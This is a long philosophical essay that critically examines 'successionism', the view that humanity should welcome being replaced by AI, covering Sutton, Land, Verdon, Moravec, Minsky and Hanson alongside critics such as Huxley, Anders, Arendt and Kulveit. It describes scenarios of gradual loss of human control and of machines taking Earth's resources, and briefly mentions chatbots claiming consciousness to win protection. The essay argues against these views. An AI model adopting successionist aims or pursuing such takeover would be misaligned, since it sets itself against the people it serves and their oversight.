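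Competition drives the process. A firm that replaces slow human work with a faster machine beats its rivals and invests the profit in more machines, so it needs people less with each round. Compact's *The Dialectic of Dark Enlightenment* adds that Land thinks capitalism has absorbed every attempt to redirect this process. He expects it to end in humanity's extinction. Science and Culture Today's *“Accelerating” Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026) quotes Lê, who reports that Land finds this "something joyous". Land cares about absolute knowledge of reality, even if no human has it, and thinks people can contribute only by getting out of the way. Lê contrasts this with Marc Andreessen, who insists that the same "techno-capital machine" works for us.

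### The shared argument

Without the features peculiar to each writer, the argument looks like this:

1. Evolution, in a sense broad enough to include markets and technology, moves towards greater intelligence.
2. Machines are the next step in that direction, and they will inevitably take over from people.
3. People should welcome what evolution favours, either because it is better than what it displaces or because nobody can prevent it.
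4. So people should welcome succession by machines.

Most defenders of the argument rely on some premises more than others. Sutton relies most on inevitability, while Verdon relies more on what physics and markets select.

### Does evolution have a direction?

The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley was Darwin's most famous defender, but he did not think natural selection always leads to progress. In *Evolution and Ethics* (1894), he explains that conditions determine which creatures are "fittest". If the northern hemisphere cooled again, the survivors might be lichens, microscopic algae and the organisms that turn snow red. A few years earlier, in a remark that appears in Clark University's *Jungle versus Garden*, he had noted that natural selection can lead to degradation, as in parasites.

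Believers in progress can point out that the earth once had only microbes and now has crows, whales and people. But most living things are still microbes, and the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould answered that even aimless change would sometimes produce something more complex, because life began about as simple as it could be. Similarly, a drunk who staggers about beside a wall will probably end up further from it without having headed anywhere.

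The trend is much clearer among machines, but Butler's mechanism explains why. People choose which designs to keep, and they have usually wanted faster and more capable ones. When they want something else, the trend stops. Airlines retired Concorde, their last supersonic airliner, in 2003, and passengers have crossed the Atlantic more slowly since.

Verdon hopes to find a deeper direction in physics, but the mathematics doesn't supply it. One of the results on which Jezos and bayeslord rely compares a process with its own reverse. If a process gives off heat *Q* to surroundings at temperature *T*, then

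P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(*Q*/*kT*)

where *k* is a constant of nature (Boltzmann's constant) and the reverse process runs through the same steps backwards. If *Q* is ten times *kT*, the forward process is about 22,000 times as probable as its reverse. The formula helps to explain why a broken egg doesn't put itself together again. It does not compare two different futures and favour the one that gives off more heat. A planet full of data centres and a planet full of meadows would both be hard to run backwards, and this tells us nothing about which of them we will get. That also depends on where things start and how quickly they can change.

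Even if the universe did favour greater energy use, that would not mean it favoured intelligence. A forest fire turns wood into heat far faster than beetles do, but the fire is not a higher stage in the forest's development.

A defender can drop the claim that evolution has a direction and still keep the forecast, since Sutton's four reasons don't depend on that claim. But "the next stage" then means only "what happens next" and no longer implies progress.

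### Is succession inevitable?

Patel accepts all four of Sutton's reasons, but the first and the last are open to doubt. People can agree to ban one thing without agreeing on how to run the world. Governments with little else in common phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. That was an easier case than AI, because industry found substitutes and no country could expect to dominate the others by cheating. The example shows that restraint doesn't require a unified point of view, but it doesn't show that restraint is likely with AI.

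Sutton's last reason is plausible between species, since humans decide what happens to chimpanzees, but less plausible among people. Brilliant physicists built the atomic bomb, but politicians decided when to use it. Intelligence helps those who seek power, but they also need money, armies or an office that others respect. Machines would have to acquire these or receive them from people.

Butler and Land suggest that this could happen as each firm or army hands over a few more decisions because its rivals are doing so. This is probably the best argument that people will lose control, but it makes the loss a result of human choices. Calling the loss "inevitable" then means that nobody will persuade enough people to stop. Unlike an eclipse, that outcome depends partly on how many people expect it, because a company that expects its rivals to build the machine anyway has little reason to hold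 back. James O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, 2025) treats inevitability as a narrative promoted by technology's "prophets", who also claim that only they can keep humanity safe. The prophets' interest in the claim is a reason to ask for better evidence, though it doesn't make the claim false.

The timescale also matters, since a person can be certain that something will happen eventually and still have good reason to delay it. "Eventually" might mean a thousand years, but BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that Sutton has put the chance of something like human-level general intelligence at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040.

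### From what evolution selects to what is good

Even if evolution favours machines, that fact alone does not show that humans should welcome being surpassed by them. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the philosopher David Hume observed that writers on morality move from describing how things are to declaring how they ought to be, without explaining the change. Premises purely about what is the case cannot establish what anyone ought to do, so the argument needs a premise about what is worth wanting as well as facts. Premise 3 is that premise, and it needs its own defence.

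Huxley thought that people accept such a premise because "fittest" is ambiguous. It sounds like "best", but in biology it means only best suited to the conditions. Evolution produced our cruel impulses as well as our kind ones, so it cannot be a reason to prefer the kind ones. "The thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist", he wrote. A reader of Verdon's essay made the same point with a story about a doctor who could treat your mother's cancer, but instead explains that the will of the universe is for her body to return its nutrients to the soil.

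Huxley concluded that moral progress depends on fighting what he called the cosmic process. In his view, a decent society tries to make as many people as possible fit to survive instead of leaving the weak to perish. The critic Leslie Stephen replied in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence* (1893) that humanity might well lose a contest with the cosmos, but the odds have no bearing on which side deserves to win.

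The American philosopher John Dewey replied to Huxley in a paper also called *Evolution and Ethics* (1898). He argued that human beings and their morals belong to nature too, so people who resist the struggle for existence are acting within nature. A gardener who pulls up weeds is using one part of nature to change another. Dewey was right, but his point weakens the successionist's argument more than Huxley's. If everything people do is part of evolution, then so is a law against superintelligent machines, and the advice to follow evolution rules out nothing. Jezos and bayeslord run into this problem when they count states and corporations among the "meta-organisms" through which the process works, yet treat a state's regulations as interference with it.

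They also argue that if earlier species had feared their successors, humans would never have existed. People may be glad that humans exist, but a good result doesn't justify every process that led to it. Some couples met only because a war drove them both from home. Their children can be glad to be alive without thinking that the war was good or that someone should start another.

Land might dismiss all these objections as further signs of human vanity. In Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), the philosopher Reza Negarestani complains about a position that "immunizes itself against reasons". Land cannot dismiss every appeal to value and still recommend that people step aside. If Lê reads him correctly, Land values knowledge of reality, as philosophers have since antiquity, though few of them have thought it worth everyone's life.

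### From inevitable to welcome

If machines will inevitably surpass humans, nobody has a duty to prevent it, and people may reasonably stop blaming themselves for it. There may also be little use in dreading it. But these are reasons for calm, which a person can also feel about a disaster, so they don't show that humans should welcome being surpassed. Cheerfulness is also risky, because cheerful people are less likely to notice if the prediction is wrong and they can still prevent the outcome.

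People who welcome succession by machines often ask others to help bring it about. CounterPunch's *The New Religion of AI Accelerationism* (2026) finds a contradiction in telling people that nothing human will survive and then urging them to speed up the process. This is not strictly a contradiction, since people can hasten an event that would happen anyway. But if their help makes a difference, something about the outcome is still undecided, and they need to know whether the outcome is good before they help.

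Sutton agrees that much is still open, because he thinks succession could turn out well or badly. He is still receptive to change because he thinks the present is pretty bad and humanity's record is poor. Patel answers that a Russian who was tired of the tsar in the early 1900s had good reason to want change, but should have asked what kind of change he would get. Sutton replies that people should try to make the future good, but that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that it go the way one wants. He later adds that he would like change to be voluntary. These last two remarks count against his own position. If people will never agree on how to run the world, as he argues in his first reason, many of them will not have volunteered for succession, and the engineers who build the successors would be imposing a future on them.

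Appealing to the point of view of the universe doesn't support the argument either. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick used that phrase for the idea that one individual's good matters no more than another's, and in that sense it gives full weight to every living person. Sutton uses it to rank stages in the universe's history. But the universe doesn't prefer stars to dust, so anyone making this argument has to explain why designed beings would be an improvement on living ones.

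### Adding a premise about value

Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) concedes that the accelerationists who accept extinction seem insane, but holds that nobody has refuted them and that their arguments are too strong to dismiss easily. Huxley had already refuted the step from what evolution selects to what is good. But a careful accelerationist can drop that step and claim instead that intelligence is good in itself, and that more of it is better, whoever has it. On this view, machines will be far more intelligent than people, so a future that belongs to them would contain more of what is good. Hume's objection no longer applies, because the argument now includes a premise about value and uses evolution only to predict what will happen.

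Jezos and bayeslord seem to assume something like this. Early in their essay, they say free energy turns into entropy, but when they discuss the will of the universe, they say it turns into "utility". Entropy is a physical quantity, while utility is usefulness to somebody, and they never explain how they get from one to the other.

Some defenders of the argument would substitute complexity for intelligence, but by one standard mathematical measure, the length of the shortest complete description, a page of random letters is more complex than a page of Shakespeare. They would need to specify the right kind of complexity, which seems hard to do without mentioning what makes Shakespeare worth reading. Faggella's "potentia", roughly the whole range of a being's powers, is a broader substitute for intelligence.

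Intelligence has a clearer meaning, but people can use it for terrible purposes. Patel reminds Sutton that the Nazis were human, and that nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of Nazis just because they were our descendants. Greater intelligence would make such a generation worse. Anyone who values intelligence regardless of its aims has to prefer a planet of brilliant torturers to a village of kind but less intelligent people. Most defenders will say that they meant intelligence in the service of good ends, or in beings who enjoy their lives, but then they need evidence that the machines would have such ends or such lives. Jezos and bayeslord assure readers that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would lose out to conscious ones. But selection acts on what a being does, and nobody has shown that a machine must be conscious to outcompete the others.

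If greater intelligence entitles machines to take humanity's place, it would also seem to entitle cleverer people to take the place of less clever ones. A defender can reply that every person has a moral status that doesn't depend on intelligence, so nobody may sacrifice one person to make room for a cleverer one. That is a good reply, but the same status would also rule out sacrificing people to make room for machines.

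If more intelligence is better, a universe with both machines and people is better than one with the same machines alone, so the premise does not favour replacement in general. Replacing people would be an improvement only if they used up resources that could support greater minds, and the universe is large enough that this needs some proof. Verdon and his co-author have another reason to keep humanity, because they think a population needs variety to adapt. The extinction of the only species known to build civilisations would be a large loss of variety.

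Valuing intelligence may even require opposing evolution. Selection favours whatever spreads most successfully, which may not be the most intelligent thing. Simple programs that copy themselves quickly might crowd out more intelligent ones that work on mathematics, just as lichens would outlast people in Huxley's frozen world. Someone who valued intelligence would then have to restrain the simple programs and protect the intelligent ones, rather than leave the outcome to competition as effective accelerationists recommend.

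## How philosophers of technology explained the wish to be surpassed

The case for welcoming machines as the next stage of evolution is weak, which raises the question of why it attracts people. Several twentieth-century philosophers asked a similar question, some when computers could do little more than arithmetic. They wanted to know why people who had built such powerful things might come to think less of themselves, and even want to exchange the human condition for another.

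### A humanity fit to master the earth

Martin Heidegger, the German philosopher who taught Hannah Arendt and Günther Anders, thought that the idea of going beyond the human arose from what the modern age required, not from anyone's wishes. He explains why in an essay on Nietzsche in *Off the Beaten Track* (1950).

Heidegger took Nietzsche's idea of a universal striving for power as a description of how the world now appears to people, who see a river as a source of electricity and a forest as timber. People in such a world face "the task of undertaking mastery of the earth", although they are unprepared for it and would rather stay as they are. On Heidegger's reading, the overman is the kind of human being who could take on this task. Similarly, a village clerk whose village grows into a city has to become a different sort of official, whether or not he wants to.

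Heidegger did not admire this mastery, and he thought Nietzsche had not understood where the drive for it came from. In later lectures he described a much gentler overman. In *The transfiguration of existence and sovereign life*, the philosopher Keith Ansell-Pearson (2009) quotes Heidegger's description of a being who is "poorer, simpler, tenderer and tougher" than existing people, and slower to decide. This quiet figure seems unsuited to running the planet, and neither of Heidegger's overmen is a machine.

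Heidegger's explanation is also difficult to test, because he does not say what would count as evidence that people could master the earth and remain as they are. Most people live with modern technology without wishing to go beyond the human, so living in a technological age cannot by itself explain why some do. But Heidegger noticed, and his students developed the idea, that people who see everything as a resource will eventually see themselves as one too, and a human being is a slow and fragile resource compared with a machine.

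Arendt opened *The Human Condition* (1958) with Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union had launched the year before. She was struck that newspapers welcomed it as a first step towards escaping the earth, as if the earth were a prison. She saw the same desire to escape in attempts to create life in a test tube and to extend the human lifespan far beyond a hundred years. To her, the future human whom scientists promised to produce seemed to be rebelling against "human existence as it has been given, a free gift from nowhere", which he wanted to exchange for something he had made himself.

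She did not doubt that people could make the exchange. She wrote that whether they should was a political question, and too important to leave to scientists or professional politicians.

Arendt's word "rebellion" seems too strong for parents who want a cure for their child's disease. It fits better when somebody wants to exchange all of human existence for something manufactured. Arendt regretted that exchange because she thought every birth brings a newcomer who can begin something nobody planned, while a being manufactured to a specification would start life as part of somebody else's plan.

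### The visitor who hid his hands

Anders, who was married to Arendt from 1929 to 1937, had described the same wish in far more detail two years earlier in *The Obsolescence of the Human* (1956). He fled Germany in 1933 and spent fourteen years in the United States before settling in Vienna. He dedicated the book to his father, the psychologist William Stern, who had taught him the idea of human dignity. An English translation by Christopher John Müller came out only in 2025.

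The book's first essay begins with entries from a diary that Anders kept in California. In March 1942 he and a friend, whom he calls T., took a guided tour of a technology exhibition. Whenever one of the complicated machines began to work, T. lowered his eyes and fell silent. He also hid his hands behind his back, as if he were ashamed of such clumsy old tools beside such precise ones.

Anders thought he had discovered a new kind of shame, which he named "Promethean shame" after the Titan in Greek myth who stole fire for humanity. People feel it before the humiliatingly high quality of the things they have made. In *The Promethean Gap*, the critical theorist Alberto Toscano stresses that the shame concerns T.'s origin. T. was ashamed of "having become instead of having been made". Engineers had calculated every part of the machines for a purpose, whereas nobody had calculated T.'s birth.

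Anders rejects the obvious objection that people should be proud of the machines because they made them. He answers that hardly anyone did. Most people come across a product in a shop or an exhibition, where it is simply "there", and it becomes theirs only if they can afford it. He thinks that people seeing a computer at work for the first time shake their heads at what it can do and feel uneasy in their own skin, and that nobody exclaims, "My goodness, aren't we great guys".

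Shame usually involves an onlooker, such as a neighbour or a god, who has caught the person out. Political Theology Network's *On the Soul and Its Discontents* points out that a person can feel Promethean shame alone with a machine. Anders writes that such a person despises himself "in the same way that things would despise him if they could".

### What a product has that a person lacks

Anders thinks people envy products for two advantages. One is that engineers can improve a product every year, while the human body stays much the same. By the 1940s, aircraft could climb and turn more sharply than their pilots could bear, so the pilot's body limited what the aircraft could do and was, in effect, a faulty component. Researchers tried to deal with this by exposing the body to extreme conditions to find its limits and push them back. Anders called these attempts "human engineering", a phrase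 he took from American English.

The other advantage is that products are replaceable. If a light bulb burns out, its owner buys another of the same model and loses nothing important. Anders called this "industrial Platonism". Plato taught that particular things perish while the ideal forms they resemble last forever, and a factory's design for a bulb similarly outlasts all the bulbs. Anders believed that many people now felt it as a handicap that they exist only once, although people usually think of this as part of their dignity. He used this to explain the craze for photographs and the worship of film stars, who exist in thousands of copies. Transhumanists who hope to copy their minds into computers would enjoy the same advantage as products, since a backup could replace a damaged copy.

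Critics of industry, especially Marxists, had long complained that it turns people into things. Anders adds that people may be unhappy because they have not become enough like things. Toscano calls this the irony of Promethean shame, in which a person accepts the factory's standard and is ashamed of falling short of it.

In Anders's account, the person then tries to improve himself by imitating instruments. An essay from the Hannah Arendt Center translates passages in which Anders describes this "imitation of instruments", a phrase he modelled on the Christian ideal of imitating Christ. One passage is a hymn from Molussia, a country that Anders invented. Its singers long to throw off their burden and stand as metal bars fitted into other bars, "as prosthesis to prosthesis", in a world without shame. Anders also noticed that people now applied to devices an old piece of moral advice that Nietzsche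 had loved, "become the one you are". They thought a device was obliged to do whatever it could do.

Anders also saw pride in this humiliation. He imagines a theologian in the year 2000 concluding that no demon had condemned people to live as machines, so they took on the demon's role themselves. The theologian says that man made himself sovereign "only in order to make himself a slave in a new way".

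T. wants to be promoted to the rank of a product, not to die out, so he is more like a transhumanist than someone who hopes for separately built successors. Going from his shame to a wish for replacement takes a further step. If the fault lies in having been born, improving people can never quite remove it, because an improved person still started out as a baby. A machine would never have the fault. Someone who fully accepted T.'s standard for himself could therefore prefer machines even to greatly altered humans.

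Political Theology Network's *Technological Totalitarianism* suggests that people may have set out to build a thinking machine out of shame. That is possible, but there are simpler explanations. The engineers who built the first electronic computers were trying to break enemy codes and calculate the paths of artillery shells.

### Making more than people can imagine

Promethean shame is part of a larger problem that Anders called the "Promethean gap". Human abilities have grown at different rates, and the ability to make things has left the others behind. The Anders scholar Jason Dawsey (2026), in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, lists four versions of the gap:

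- between making something and imagining it
- between doing something and feeling anything about it
- between knowledge and conscience
- between a manufactured device and the human body

The last of these produces the shame that T. felt. The others are more dangerous, and Anders's main example is the hydrogen bomb. People can build one, but they cannot imagine what it would do or mourn those it would kill. He put rough numbers on this in an essay he sent to Claude Eatherly, an American airman who took part in the Hiroshima mission and later repented. A person can repent of murdering one person and may be able to imagine murdering ten, he wrote, but killing a hundred thousand "causes no difficulties whatsoever". People could once imagine far more than they could do, but Anders thought this had reversed.

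The gap makes it easier to give up control, because someone who cannot feel the weight of a decision will not miss it much when a machine takes it over. *Technological Totalitarianism* quotes a passage in which Anders describes computers taking over responsibility while people stand by, "washing their hands in innocence". Anders's own example is less convincing. He claimed that in the Korean War the United States took strategic decisions away from General Douglas MacArthur and gave them to an "electronic brain", but historians say President Truman dismissed MacArthur for publicly opposing his policy.

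The gap may also help explain why people can talk calmly about replacement. The AI researcher who told Sigal Samuel that he was okay with humanity not surviving was talking about the deaths of some eight billion people, which nobody can picture. If Anders is right, the researcher's calm shows little about how bad the event would be. But nobody can picture a galaxy full of happy machines either, so someone who finds that prospect cold or empty may just be failing to imagine it.

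Anders thought that people had to train their imagination and feelings to catch up with what they make, rather than give up, much as the Jesuits had trained theirs with the spiritual exercises devised by their founder, Ignatius of Loyola.

### How far shame explains it

Anders built a theory of modern humanity on the behaviour of one friend at an exhibition, and he admitted that he exaggerated. Toscano quotes his defence that some things are invisible to the naked eye and people must "exaggerate or give up on knowing them". Other people can check what a microscope shows by looking through it, but Anders offers no way to check what his exaggeration shows. He even wrote that people who deny feeling Promethean shame do so because they would blush to admit it. If denying the shame is a sign of it, no one's answer could count against the theory.

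People who openly admired machines provide a better test. Toscano takes two from the early twentieth century, the Italian poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti and the Soviet film-maker Dziga Vertov, and suggests that Promethean shame drove both.

Marinetti founded Futurism, an artistic movement that celebrated speed and war, and he later supported fascism. In 1911 he predicted the "imminent and inevitable identification of man and motor". He wanted a new type of human that would be free of love and moral suffering and would grow new organs as it adapted to machines, including a kind of prow on the chest for flying. Marinetti fits half of what Anders describes. He despised the body he had, hated everything to do with women and birth, and wanted to avoid having been born. But he also wanted to be unique, not replaceable. His hero was the lone pilot in a dangerous aeroplane, and Toscano thinks this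 fantasy protected Marinetti from the crowds and factories of Milan, where he felt small.

The theory fits Vertov much less well. He thought the camera saw better than the human eye, and he was cheerful about it. He wrote that people cannot improve their eyes but "can endlessly perfect the camera". He wanted film to show workers the society they were building, so the camera's superiority was useful to them. Toscano himself notes that Vertov did not share Marinetti's horror of birth and filmed it openly. If Vertov felt any shame, it is hard to find in his writing. His example shows that someone can be delighted that a machine outperforms people and still want it to work for them.

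Dawsey raises a different objection, that Anders blames machines for what capitalism does. Anders claimed that workers longed to overcome their bodily limits to keep up with production. But a warehouse packer who wishes she could work as fast as the conveyor belt may have no feelings about her birth. Her employer has set the belt's speed and will dismiss her if she falls behind. She is afraid of losing her wages, and she would stop wishing to be faster if the belt slowed down. Toscano agrees that Anders needs an account of capital as well as of technology.

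Dawsey's objection fits the packer better than T., who had no job to lose at the exhibition. Fear, grief and shame can all make people feel inferior to machines, and they are easy to confuse. The blog post *Fear of AI is nothing new* applies Anders's idea to a software engineer who wrote about machines doing what was once "the exclusive domain of skull meat". The contempt for flesh in that phrase could have come from Anders's book. But the engineer complained that nothing he did would matter any more, which sounds more like grief. The same post quotes another experienced developer, Manton Reece, who was more hopeful about the change. A diary cannot show whether shame is common among people whom machines have beaten, which would take surveys and experiments to establish.

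### Sloterdijk and Lyotard on leaving the body behind

T.'s shame depends on a sharp contrast between what is born and what is made. Peter Sloterdijk, another German philosopher, denies that the contrast is sharp. In his lecture "Rules for the Human Zoo" (1999), a reply to Heidegger's *Letter on Humanism*, he argued that humanists had always tried to tame people by giving them good books, and that this no longer worked in an age of mass media. He thought people would need rules for deliberately breeding human beings, since genetic technology might soon make this possible. The lecture caused a scandal in Germany, where it reminded many readers of Nazi eugenics.

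Ansell-Pearson connects the lecture with Sloterdijk's other work, where he claims that technology turned our prehuman ancestors into human beings. The first people already held stones. If so, people who alter themselves with technology "do nothing perverse", and T. had no reason to be ashamed, because he was already partly a product.

Ansell-Pearson admires Sloterdijk but thinks he is too uncritical of intelligent technologies. Sloterdijk expects them to end mastery, because a network has no master to rebel against. Ansell-Pearson calls this view naive. For Nietzsche, the future of intelligence depended on who would be masters of the earth, and that question remains even when the machinery becomes more complex. A bank's customers may have no one to argue with when a program is used to reject their applications, but somebody still decided to use the program.

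Ansell-Pearson also distinguishes a bad conception of the overman, which expresses a desire "not to be human, not to be of the earth", from a good one, which affirms the human condition and deepens it. He argues that Nietzsche thought existence could not be corrected, but that people could transform how they live it. By that standard T. is very far from the overman, since he wants a correction and would gladly accept a manufactured one.

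The French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard considered a motive other than shame, the wish for thought to outlast the earth. His essay "Can Thought Go On without a Body?" (1988) is a dialogue between two speakers called "He" and "She". "He" begins with the fact that the sun will die in about four and a half billion years and destroy the earth. Every human question will end then, because nobody will be left to ask it. "He" argues that thought can survive only if it can run on something other than a living body, and suggests that technology has been developing toward this all along.

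He then raises a difficulty for his own proposal. Besides calculating, people see things from where they stand, notice resemblances and make judgments for which they have no rule, and they learn to do this by having bodies. She goes further and argues that thinking hurts. Writers and painters have to endure not knowing what comes next and resist the ready-made answers that come to mind. She adds that people think because they lack something, and that the difference between the sexes is the deepest example of this. A machine that truly carried on human thought would have to desire, and to suffer from what it had not yet thought.

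Her argument doesn't settle whether anyone could build such a machine, but it creates a problem for the person who wants to be surpassed because he is ashamed. He hopes to leave behind the needy, suffering creature that was born, but if she is right, thought needs most of what he is ashamed of. A defender could reply that she has described only how humans think, and that other ways of thinking might be just as good. A defender who says this must give up the hope of saving human thought from the sun's death, but might still justify making something new. Neither aim is urgent, since people could spend a million years deciding and still have almost all of the time left before the sun dies.

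### An ideology that takes away discomfort

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, offers a more recent diagnosis in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). He is mainly interested in the people who build machines, whereas Anders began with how people feel in front of machines that others have built.

Kulveit's explanation starts with cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict. Most people who work on advanced AI know the argument that it might escape human control and destroy everything they care about. They also want to think of themselves as good, and they work every day to make AI more capable. Kulveit adds the sadness of expecting machines to make one's skills and achievements irrelevant, and the dread of thinking about extinction. People also want to be on the winning side of history, and for centuries they have had good reason to associate new technology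 with a better life.

Successionism removes all of this discomfort. If machines ought to inherit the world, the engineer is a hero, she is advancing historical progress, and the future will be good. Kulveit argues that people keep recombining existing ideas, and that the combinations that bring relief are more likely to spread. These ideas include contempt for humanity, opposition to speciesism, the thought that AI systems are our children, and stories in which progress is unstoppable. He also finds remnants of Futurism, and quotes the passage in Marc Andreessen's manifesto that paraphrases Marinetti. He does not suppose that anyone designed the ideology to bring relief.

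A chatbot that claims to be conscious can lead people to protect it, and Kulveit expects such chatbots to spread milder versions of successionism, in which humans and machines are partners in the evolution of the cosmos.

Kulveit's account has an advantage over Anders's because it makes a prediction. The discomfort should be strongest among people close to the development of advanced AI, so successionism should be more common among them than among people in other fields. Faggella's symposium in New York, which had guests from AI companies, fits this prediction. But it could also be explained by people in the industry having heard the arguments for successionism when people elsewhere have not. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to compare people who know the arguments equally well but differ in how much they have to feel guilty about.

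The account also has to explain why only a few engineers become successionists. Kulveit points out that engineers can relieve their discomfort in other ways, such as by telling themselves that the risk is small or that it is better for responsible people to build the technology first. These beliefs are more common and less drastic, so discomfort alone cannot explain why someone chooses successionism instead.

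One reader of the post doubted that successionists feel the discomfort. He thought most of them had never seriously considered the dangers because they assumed that progress is good. If so, they had no discomfort to relieve. This seems true of the cheerful accelerationists, but Kulveit's account may fit people who once worried about AI and then went to work on it.

Another reader called it bad form to psychologise one's opponents before answering their arguments, and wished Kulveit had written separate posts about how ideologies spread, why successionism is wrong, and why it spreads. Kulveit had said openly that he would set aside whether the ideology was true, though an appendix to the post answers it briefly. There he accuses successionists of defending the modest claim that some kind of succession might one day be desirable, and then behaving as if they had shown that whatever succession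 comes about will be good. Readers can assess that argument without knowing anything about an engineer's feelings. The objection still has some force, because readers who have just learned that a belief relieves distress are less likely to consider it fairly.

### What a motive can show

Even if everyone who welcomes succession does so out of shame or guilt, they may still be right about it. But motives matter when people ask to be trusted. If an AI company's chief scientist says he has thought hard about humanity's replacement and accepted it, his acceptance is poor evidence if he would have needed to reach it whether or not the replacement was good. Readers can check any argument he gives without trusting him. Motives matter more when someone has no argument, only a wish, such as the one Sorgner described to be a posthuman's ancestor. A person with such a wish has reason to ask where it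 came from. If he finds that he wants to be surpassed because he has been judging himself as a product, he may decide that this was the wrong standard and stop wanting it. If he still wants it, Anders has no further objection.

People who resist succession have motives too. Some would lose income or standing if machines did their work, and many are afraid of dying. Those who warn about AI can also cast themselves as heroes who saved the world. Anders's early writings could help explain their motives as well. Political Theology Network recounts a creation myth he wrote for Molussia, in which the gods finish the world and then, out of boredom, add the human being, kneaded but not baked. Everything else has a purpose and could do without humans. Anders thought people resented this so much that they wanted to "take revenge on the world" by making it depend on them. A successionist could say that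 the defenders of humanity feel the same resentment towards a future that could do without them.

The reader who objected to Kulveit's psychologising made a similar point, saying that one could write much the same post about the "AI safety" movement. Kulveit partly agreed, replying that he had some of the same concerns about beliefs in AI doom and had made notes on them, but had no draft yet. Such a post might explain why fear of AI spreads, but it would not establish whether the danger is real.

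## The argument that machines are our children

Shame and guilt are bad reasons for wanting to be surpassed, but parents often want it for a good one. A bus driver whose daughter becomes a surgeon is usually delighted, and people would think less of him if he weren't. Several writers on AI have asked humanity to feel the same way about its machines. Their argument is short:

1. Good parents are glad when their children surpass them.
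2. Advanced machines are our children, or will be.
3. So we should be glad when they surpass us.

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit describes a bolder version of the argument, in which machines should inherit the world from us because we created them. Much of the trouble with this argument is that parents can be glad their child does well without leaving her everything.

### Moravec, Minsky and Hanson

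Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the comparison famous with his book *Mind Children* (1988), which likened the machines of the time to newborns that still needed parental care. He argued that people pass on culture as well as DNA. They do this through example, language and books, and recently, he added in *The Universal Robot* (1991), through machines. Culture changes much faster than DNA, and Moravec expected machines to take over more and more of it until they could maintain, copy and improve themselves. Then "our DNA will find itself out of a job", he wrote, because culture could pass from one generation of machines to the next without people.

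In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, a synopsis of his later book *Robot*, Moravec argued that future machines will be "ourselves in more potent form", so people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". Before bowing out, people can probably arrange a comfortable retirement. Engineers could build "tame" superintelligences that would look after people for a while, as some children look after elderly parents. But he thought the future belonged to the "wild" ones, which nobody constrains.

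According to *Superhumanism* (1995), an interview by the science fiction writer Charles Platt for Wired, Moravec expected robots to do every job better than people by about 2040, and wanted to tax automated companies to pay everyone a pension from birth. He thought a company would eventually fail and abandon its robots in space, where they would multiply and compete without supervision. He did not think humanity would last long once they came back for the earth's resources, though he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless". He refused to call this a demise, because he said robots would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults.

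*The Universal Robot* describes a gentler future, in which the machines spread through space and leave the earth to people as a nature reserve. Moravec thought of the machines as our children both in this future and in the one where humanity does not survive.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, took up Moravec's phrase in Scientific American. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), he concludes that they will, "but they will be our children". Most of the article is about living longer. Minsky expects doctors to replace worn-out organs, then parts of the brain, and finally the whole brain, so that people will turn themselves into machines. He sees little sense in asking whether machines will replace us, because he doesn't want to divide the future into "us" and "them".

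A woman whose neurons are replaced one at a time may still be the same woman afterwards. If so, she has survived an operation rather than had a child. But Minsky also uses "mind-children" for minds that engineers would design to think a million times faster than ours, so that half a minute would seem to them as long as a year. Her wish to survive gives her no reason to welcome those minds.

Minsky seems to have hoped to be one of the mind-children himself, and had little wish to make way for them. He describes an octopus that stops eating after it spawns and starves to death, and suggests that evolution may favour offspring whose parents are not around to compete with them. If someone removes a certain gland, the octopus goes on eating and lives twice as long. Minsky wanted people to escape the same fate. Some of the people he polled said that the old must die so that the young can weed out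 worn-out ideas, but he was not persuaded.

People still confuse uploading themselves with creating machine children, although uploading, if it works, doesn't create a new person. Laura Spinney's *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (2026) describes a dinner in Silicon Valley where the host, as one guest paraphrased him, marvelled that they were the last generation who would need to think about having children biologically, because they could upload their consciousness instead.

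The economist Robin Hanson claims that machines are literally our descendants. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* he responds to critics who called this a crazy metaphor because AI systems have no DNA and do not belong to our species. He argues that "descendant" is a technical term in the general theory of selection, and that evolution by DNA is only a special case. A thing's descendants are the similar things it tends to cause later, provided they have the same tendency. On this definition, someone who picks up another person's habits is that person's cultural descendant. Hanson accepts that even a kicked pebble has descendants in the pebbles it knocks forward, although they inherit very little and soon stop rolling.

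He thinks evolved creatures are reliably wary of rivals who live alongside them, even similar ones, and reliably indulgent towards descendants, even very different ones. Future AI systems are descendants, so he thinks we should indulge them. By his account, the descendants most worth indulging

- inherit the most features from us
- most need our support
- do the least harm to our other descendants
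- seem most likely to reproduce and spread in a broad range of circumstances.

Hanson expects advanced AI to do well by these standards, because it is already inheriting as much of human culture as it can.

### What makes someone a child

Machines aren't biologically descended from us, but adopted children aren't biologically descended from their parents either. Moravec became infertile after cancer treatment and was stepfather to his wife's two children. Anyone who says machines can't be our children because they lack our genes would have to explain why the same reasoning doesn't apply to his stepchildren.

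Perhaps upbringing matters more. Urbanomic's *After the Machine Child* quotes Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to write a program that simulates a child's mind and then educate it. Developers now do something loosely similar when they train a system on human writing and correct its answers. Richard Sutton has compared AI to children whom we guide until they become their own beings. But long training doesn't by itself make something our child, since we also train police dogs at length. Parents teach a child largely for her own sake, and expect her to use what she learns for her own purposes. Farmers used to raise children partly for their labour, but a farmer who wanted nothing for his son except work would have been a bad father.

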